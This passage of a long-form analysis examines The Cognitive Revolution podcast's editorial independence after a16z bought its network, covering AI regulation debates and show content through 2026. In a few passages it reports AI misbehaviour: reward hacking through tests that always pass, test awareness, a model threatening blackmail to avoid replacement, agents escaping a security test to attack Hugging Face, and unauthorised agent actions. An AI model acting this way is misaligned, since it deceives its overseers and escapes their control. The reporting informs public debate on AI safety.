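Labenz liked the idea that companies could join such a scheme and leave it later. He had often suggested that AI laws should expire after three to five years, in case lawmakers got them wrong. Perault liked experiments in general, but said that even a temporary rule could be like making a runner wear a 20-pound backpack for the first mile.

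He was more positive about SB 813 than about the RAISE Act, and said a16z was still studying it. He thought lawmakers would eventually have to decide who could sue over AI, and few other bills tried to. But he didn't accept that the scheme was really voluntary. If immunity cost $20 billion, he said, every large company would buy it, leaving the small ones to face the lawsuits.

Labenz hadn't thought much about this objection and promised to raise it with the bill's supporters. He did so in *Private Governance*, a July episode of The Cognitive Revolution, with Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had developed the idea, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it. He said the objection came from Perault and a16z, and offered his guests the blunt reply that a disadvantage for startups might be worth accepting.

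Freedman didn't want to make that argument. He said certifiers could set lighter requirements for small, low-risk products, and that a certificate would help an unknown startup win a bank's trust. He also described a weaker protection than full immunity. In court, the certificate would count as evidence that the company had been careful, but the plaintiff could still try to prove otherwise. That made Perault's $20 billion example less alarming, though it didn't settle what certification would cost.

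Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary system of independent assessors and doesn't list protection from lawsuits among the bill's main provisions.

### How hard Labenz pressed

Labenz said in his introduction that he was struck by how much a16z had in common with people in AI safety, himself included. Many of them were libertarians who admired entrepreneurs and feared concentrated power. He thought their disagreements were mostly about facts, such as how powerful AI would become and how soon. He said he would change his own policy views if researchers found a way to control AI reliably, and he hoped that evidence of AI systems misbehaving would change some accelerationists' minds.

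The interview was friendly, and Labenz took about twenty minutes to reach the dispute over regulating development. He then made the case for prevention several times and didn't pretend that Perault had answered it. But he didn't challenge the reply about consumer fact sheets. Perault volunteered some of what a16z stood to gain from the policies it was promoting, and Labenz didn't ask for more. He also didn't ask about the firm's lobbying or its purchase of the network.

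He had pushed Casado harder in their debate a year earlier. The change of owner might explain the difference, but so might the guests' backgrounds. Casado is a computer scientist, whereas Perault said early on that he wasn't an engineer and had never been good at predicting technology.

Labenz's interview was better than the one Torenberg did with Perault and McCune on a16z's own podcast that September. Torenberg talked about what "we" had announced and asked his guests to outline the agenda. When McCune blamed a well-funded campaign by effective altruists, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, for frightening politicians, Torenberg asked whether officials in the previous administration had really shared those fears or had seen some political benefit in them. He was talking to colleagues, and he didn't put the case for prevention to them as Labenz had.

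### The two disclaimers

Labenz ended his introduction to the Perault episode with two disclaimers, his own and one from a16z, and reminded listeners that a16z had recently bought the network. In his own, he said he was "solely responsible for all content on The Cognitive Revolution" and had been "under no pressure and received no consideration" to have Perault on. In law, "consideration" means something of value received in a bargain.

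He then said he had followed his usual practice of letting guests see the questions in advance, review the edited episode and request further cuts. In this case, he said, "no topics were off the table and nothing meaningful was cut".

The second disclaimer, which he read out word for word, was a16z's legal notice about investments. It said the episode was "for general educational purposes only" and was not a recommendation to buy, hold or sell anything. It said Turpentine was "an acquisition of a16z Holdings, L.L.C." and not a bank, investment adviser or broker-dealer. It also said that the episode might include paid advertisements, that the people and companies in it were not endorsing a16z's investment business, and that Turpentine was not endorsing them. Finally, it said that investors can lose their money, that past results don't predict future ones, that listeners should consult professionals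 before making financial decisions, and that Turpentine did not guarantee the information was accurate.

A notice like this helps protect a16z if a listener loses money and blames the podcast. It also discloses who owns the network, although listeners have to find that in a paragraph of legal language. It doesn't mention a16z's interest in AI laws or guarantee Labenz any editorial freedom. The episode description on the show's website includes a16z's notice but not Labenz's statement about independence.

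Labenz's statement is much more informative. He would know if someone had pressed him to book Perault or paid him for it, and he would have risked his reputation by lying. But he spoke only about this booking, and didn't say how the show and a16z shared advertising money or whether the firm had a contractual right to overrule him. Giving Perault a guest's usual chance to request cuts was fair, but Perault worked for the network's owner. "Nothing meaningful" leaves room for small cuts, and listeners have to trust Labenz's judgement about what mattered.

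Labenz's actions are better evidence of his independence than his statements, because a host can be cautious without realising it. He gave Bores an episode first, criticised a16z's position in his introduction, and took Perault's objection to the people best placed to answer it. Booking Casado and Perault isn't suspicious in itself, since Casado had appeared before the sale and Perault had already discussed startups and regulation in February on the Technology Policy Institute's podcast, in *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025).

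Still, this was a fairly easy test. Perault got an hour to explain the firm's policies to an audience that cared about them, and Labenz treated him politely, so even an owner that wanted to control the show would have had little reason to interfere. An episode about a failure at one of a16z's own companies, or about the firm's political spending, would have been a harder test.

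## The show under its new owner (late 2025 to December 2026)

In October 2025, four months after the Perault interview, Labenz appeared on a16z's own podcast for the first time. Labenz and Torenberg (2025), in *Is AI Slowing Down?*, discussed whether progress in AI had stalled, which many people had begun to wonder after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that summer. Torenberg asked the questions, as he had in the second episode of The Cognitive Revolution, and mentioned that the two had been podcast partners for a long time. Labenz re-released the conversation on his own feed as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*

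### Labenz on a16z's podcast

They started with Cal Newport, a writer and computer scientist who had argued in the New Yorker that language models had stopped improving much. Labenz agreed with Newport that students were using AI to avoid mental effort, and admitted doing the same when he wrote code. But he thought Newport had confused two questions: whether AI is good for people and whether it is getting better. Labenz could be lazy about code partly because the models had become good enough to rely on.

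He compared GPT-5 and its rivals with the original GPT-4. The first public version of GPT-4 could take in about 15 pages of text, and the newest models could reason accurately over dozens of scientific papers. GPT-4 had struggled with high-school mathematics, but models from more than one company had now reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google had also built an "AI co-scientist", which splits the scientific method into steps and has a language model work on each. It proposed the right answer to a virology problem that researchers had solved but not yet published.

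Labenz thought people had missed this progress because OpenAI released so many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The launch also went badly because the software meant to send hard questions to a stronger model broke, so everyone got answers from the weaker one.

Labenz was less convincing about whether larger models were still worth building. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored about 65% on a test of obscure facts, against roughly 50% for OpenAI's previous models. He called this a significant leap. He thought OpenAI had withdrawn the model because it was so big and expensive to run, at more than ten times the price of GPT-5. He said the company was focusing on training smaller models to reason because that seemed to bring faster progress. But a gain of that size at that price also fits Newport's idea of diminishing returns fairly well. The results in mathematics and science are better evidence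 that AI as a whole hadn't stalled.

If Labenz was right about progress, his worries about control were more urgent. He cited OpenAI's finding that its o3 model could do about 40% of the code changes the company's research engineers had made, up from a few per cent for earlier models. A company with a few hundred such engineers might soon have the equivalent of an unlimited number. He was "not super comfortable" with companies letting AI improve AI when they couldn't reliably predict or control their existing models.

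He also described models that cheated in training, for example by writing software tests that always pass, and models that noticed when someone was testing them. In an experiment by Anthropic, a model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Developers reduced such behaviour with each release but never eliminated it. Meanwhile, the length of task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every four to seven months. At the faster rate, it would grow from two hours to about two weeks in two years. Labenz imagined paying $100 for two weeks of work and accepting a one in 10,000 chance that the AI would seriously attack him. The odds were only illustrative, but even a risk that small would produce many accidents among a billion users.

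Torenberg didn't dispute any of this or ask a follow-up question. He then asked about Chinese AI models, and Labenz replied that "the real other are the AIs, not the Chinese". Labenz said an arms race between the two countries would itself increase the risk to humanity. Earlier, Torenberg had raised the opposite worry, that AI might advance too slowly for an economy that now depended on it. Near the end, he asked for something uplifting.

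a16z's summary of the episode mentions automation, agents and a "positive vision" but none of the dangers. Labenz's introduction for his own listeners warned that the most dangerous mistake would be to decide there was nothing major to worry about. The firm did publish his warnings in full, though, to an audience of founders and investors who might not have heard them otherwise. His main argument, that AI was still improving quickly, also suited a firm with so much money in AI. Neither man brought up the safety laws that a16z was fighting.

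### a16z's other outlets

The firm was also building up media under its own name. Its New Media team published frequently on a16z's channels, and in April 2026 it launched Monitoring the Situation, a network on X. Torenberg became a regular on the a16z podcast, by then called The a16z Show. He appeared in one episode with Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, a company in which both Torenberg and Andreessen had invested.

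a16z could promote its companies and its views on regulation through outlets like these, so it had little need to make Labenz sound like the rest of the firm. Owning his show still gave it access to an audience that followed AI closely. The Turpentine name remained in The Cognitive Revolution's credits and directory listings.

### Alex Bores and the a16z-backed super PAC

On the show's first live programme, on 17 December 2025, Labenz asked Alex Bores about a16z's political spending. Bores was the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *Alex Bores*, a page on the website of the later spin-off AI:AM, gives the programme's date.

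Labenz presented The Cognitive Revolution's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show* with Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who now builds AI products. In the first part, Labenz said he could no longer keep up with the whole field as an "AI scout". He would try nine conversations of about twenty minutes each instead of spending an hour and a half with one person. Narayanan added that long interviews often come after someone has finished a body of work, and he wanted to talk to people while they were in the middle of it.

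Bores appeared in the second part of the *Live Show*. He said that Leading the Future, a super PAC, had $100 million from a16z (the owner of Labenz's network), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors to oppose politicians who wanted to regulate AI. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Bores said the group had named him as a target and was already running advertisements against him. Odd Lots' *Meet the Politician the AI Industry Is Trying to Stop* (2025), a podcast episode released the next day, also reports that the group was targeting him, mainly because of the RAISE Act.

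Labenz named a16z as one of the group's backers and said he didn't really understand its objection. The bill seemed to him much like the safety policies AI companies had already written for themselves. Bores, who had a computer science degree and had worked at the software company Palantir, seemed like someone the industry could work with. Labenz also wondered whether the advertisements would backfire, given how unpopular AI was in polls.

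Bores thought they were helping him so far, because they told voters that he wanted to regulate AI, which most voters liked, and had brought him donations and volunteers. He suspected that the group was also addressing any candidate thinking of campaigning on AI, as well as New York's governor, who had until that Saturday to sign or veto the bill. He said she was under pressure to make it more like SB 53, a California law that mostly requires companies to be open about their safety practices. The same companies already had to obey that law, so he compared copying it to being the 39th state to ratify a constitutional amendment when 38 are enough.

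Narayanan asked what counted as an extreme risk. Bores said the bill covered cases where an AI caused at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, either by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or by committing a crime on its own. Like Labenz in his argument with Perault, he thought some harms were too serious to leave to the courts afterwards. He compared the bill to national security, where officials try to prevent attacks.

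This was a much harder test of the show's independence than the Perault interview. Labenz questioned a16z's motives in front of Bores, whom the firm was spending money to defeat, and the episode notes refer to "a16z-backed ads". But he didn't mention during the exchange that a16z owned his network. Nobody from the firm was there to reply, and Labenz was easier on Bores than he had been on Casado. The next guest, Dean Ball, could at least offer a different view of regulation. He had opposed California's SB 1047 on the show in 2024 and had since advised the White House on AI.

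Bores lost the Democratic primary the following summer (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, *Scaling Laws*, 2026). About ten candidates had declared, so the result doesn't show how much the advertisements mattered.

### AI in the AM

Labenz and Narayanan held a second live programme on 11 February 2026. AI:AM's *Cognitive Revolution LIVE* (2026) lists guests including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which studies national security risks from AI. The hosts gave the third programme a name in April, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Welcome to AI in the AM*, and said the series would stay on the show's feed for now but might later become a separate podcast. By June they were going live most weekday mornings and releasing a shorter version for regular listeners, as Labenz explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026). They relaunched the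 series on 17 August, with four programmes that week and three the next.

According to AI:AM's website, *The room AI is built in. On the record*, Narayanan "leans toward deployment" and Labenz towards research, safety and the risks of rapid progress. That sounds like Torenberg and Labenz in 2023, but Narayanan argues his own position, whereas Torenberg usually asked about other people's optimism and kept his opinion to himself.

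He did so in the relaunch-week edition of *AI in the AM*. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had recently left Google DeepMind, called OpenAI negligent for publishing research on monitoring its models' reasoning but not doing that monitoring in its own tests. Narayanan replied that every startup is held together with duct tape, and that large companies routinely leave known security holes open. Turner didn't think this excused a ten-year-old company that was among the most valuable in America. Labenz partly accepted Narayanan's point about ordinary companies, but said AI was now such a powerful and surprising problem solver that ordinary standards weren't good enough.

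Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents did something unauthorised in 19 of 122 runs, about 15%, though he considered only one case egregious. He also said that the researchers running the tests were not the first to notice the problem in any of the recent incidents. OpenAI discovered one incident because its agents overloaded an internal software system they were using as a message board.

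Labenz suggested limiting the computing power a company could use to train its next internal model, based on how much it had used for its best public one. A year earlier he had asked Perault only whether companies should disclose what their secret models could do. A limit on training would go much further, and it was the sort of rule on development that a16z opposed.

His own language had also become stronger. In April, after attacks on Sam Altman's home, he condemned the violence but said people were right to be alarmed by what AI companies were doing. "A 1 in 20 chance of human extinction is not low," he wrote, and he encouraged people to push for regulation and international treaties. His estimate of the danger hadn't obviously changed since 2023, but he was now much more willing to urge people to act on it.

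He was still in favour of technology, however. In August he supported building more data centres, because he thought people would need them to get the everyday benefits of AI. He was afraid that AI would go the way of nuclear technology, which had produced plenty of weapons and too little cheap energy. He hoped that data-centre companies would simply pay local residents to accept them.

### Episodes before and after the sale

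The show's first twenty episodes, in 2023, were mostly interviews with people building AI products. A small sample from after the sale is more evenly divided. In April 2026, Apple Podcasts listed the eight most recent episodes, going back to 16 March. By the main subject of their descriptions, four were interviews about companies' products. Three were conversations that dealt at length with the risks of advanced AI, with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Labenz himself, and two of these were cross-posts from other podcasts. The eighth was a general talk by Labenz that covered both products and risks.

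Eight episodes are too few to establish a trend, but episodes from other dates fit the same pattern. In December 2025 the show re-released a debate on whether to ban superintelligence, according to Live Radio UK's listing. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026) includes a discussion from the week of 22 June 2026 about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of society by handing it over to AI a little at a time. Two of the three newest episodes on Pod Engine at the start of December 2026 were also about AI risk or safety policy. The third was an interview with a founder of Lovable, which makes software for building apps.

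Guests from a16z didn't come to dominate the show either. Perault came on in June 2025, and Labenz told Torenberg that October that he had also interviewed Anjney Midha of a16z, whose account of how AI looks to smaller countries he admired. But no a16z employee was among the nine guests in December 2025, the nine in the relaunch week, or the guests in the eight episodes on Apple's list. Labenz also had the RAISE Act's sponsor on twice after the sale.

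None of this suggests that the show moved towards its owner's opinions, and if anything it moved away from them. AI systems were becoming more capable and causing real incidents, which is probably enough to explain the change. But a count of episodes can't reveal any interviews that Labenz decided not to do.

a16z wasn't the only company with an interest in the show. Anthropic advertised Claude in seven of the eight episodes on Apple's list, and Google sponsored the December live programme. Labenz was therefore taking money from two of the companies whose models he was assessing for his listeners. In December, at least, this didn't protect Google from criticism. Mowshowitz said its Gemini 3 would be dangerous if anyone gave it real power, and that it had made him more pessimistic about humanity's chances.

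### The tie to a16z in December 2026

By 1 December, Pod Engine's listing named Labenz and Narayanan as hosts, but its description still named Torenberg as a host and placed the show in Turpentine. Torenberg had stopped interviewing regularly in 2023, so the description is poor evidence of who ran or owned the show three years later.

The closing credits of the August relaunch episode are better evidence. They describe the show as part of the Turpentine Network, "which is now part of A16Z". Labenz may have reused an older recording, but it must date from after the sale, and he was still adding it to new episodes sixteen months later. The show most likely still belonged to the network in December 2026.

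According to the same credits, AI Podcasting produces the show, and companies that want to sponsor it can use its website or message Labenz directly. In 2023, Turpentine arranged advertisements across several shows. It may still have been doing so, but sponsors no longer had to go through it. AI in the AM also offered its own sponsorships. Its website described it as "an independent live briefing", though its episodes went out on a feed whose credits named a16z. The website mentioned the firm once, when it listed Marc Andreessen among the well-known people who followed the hosts on X.
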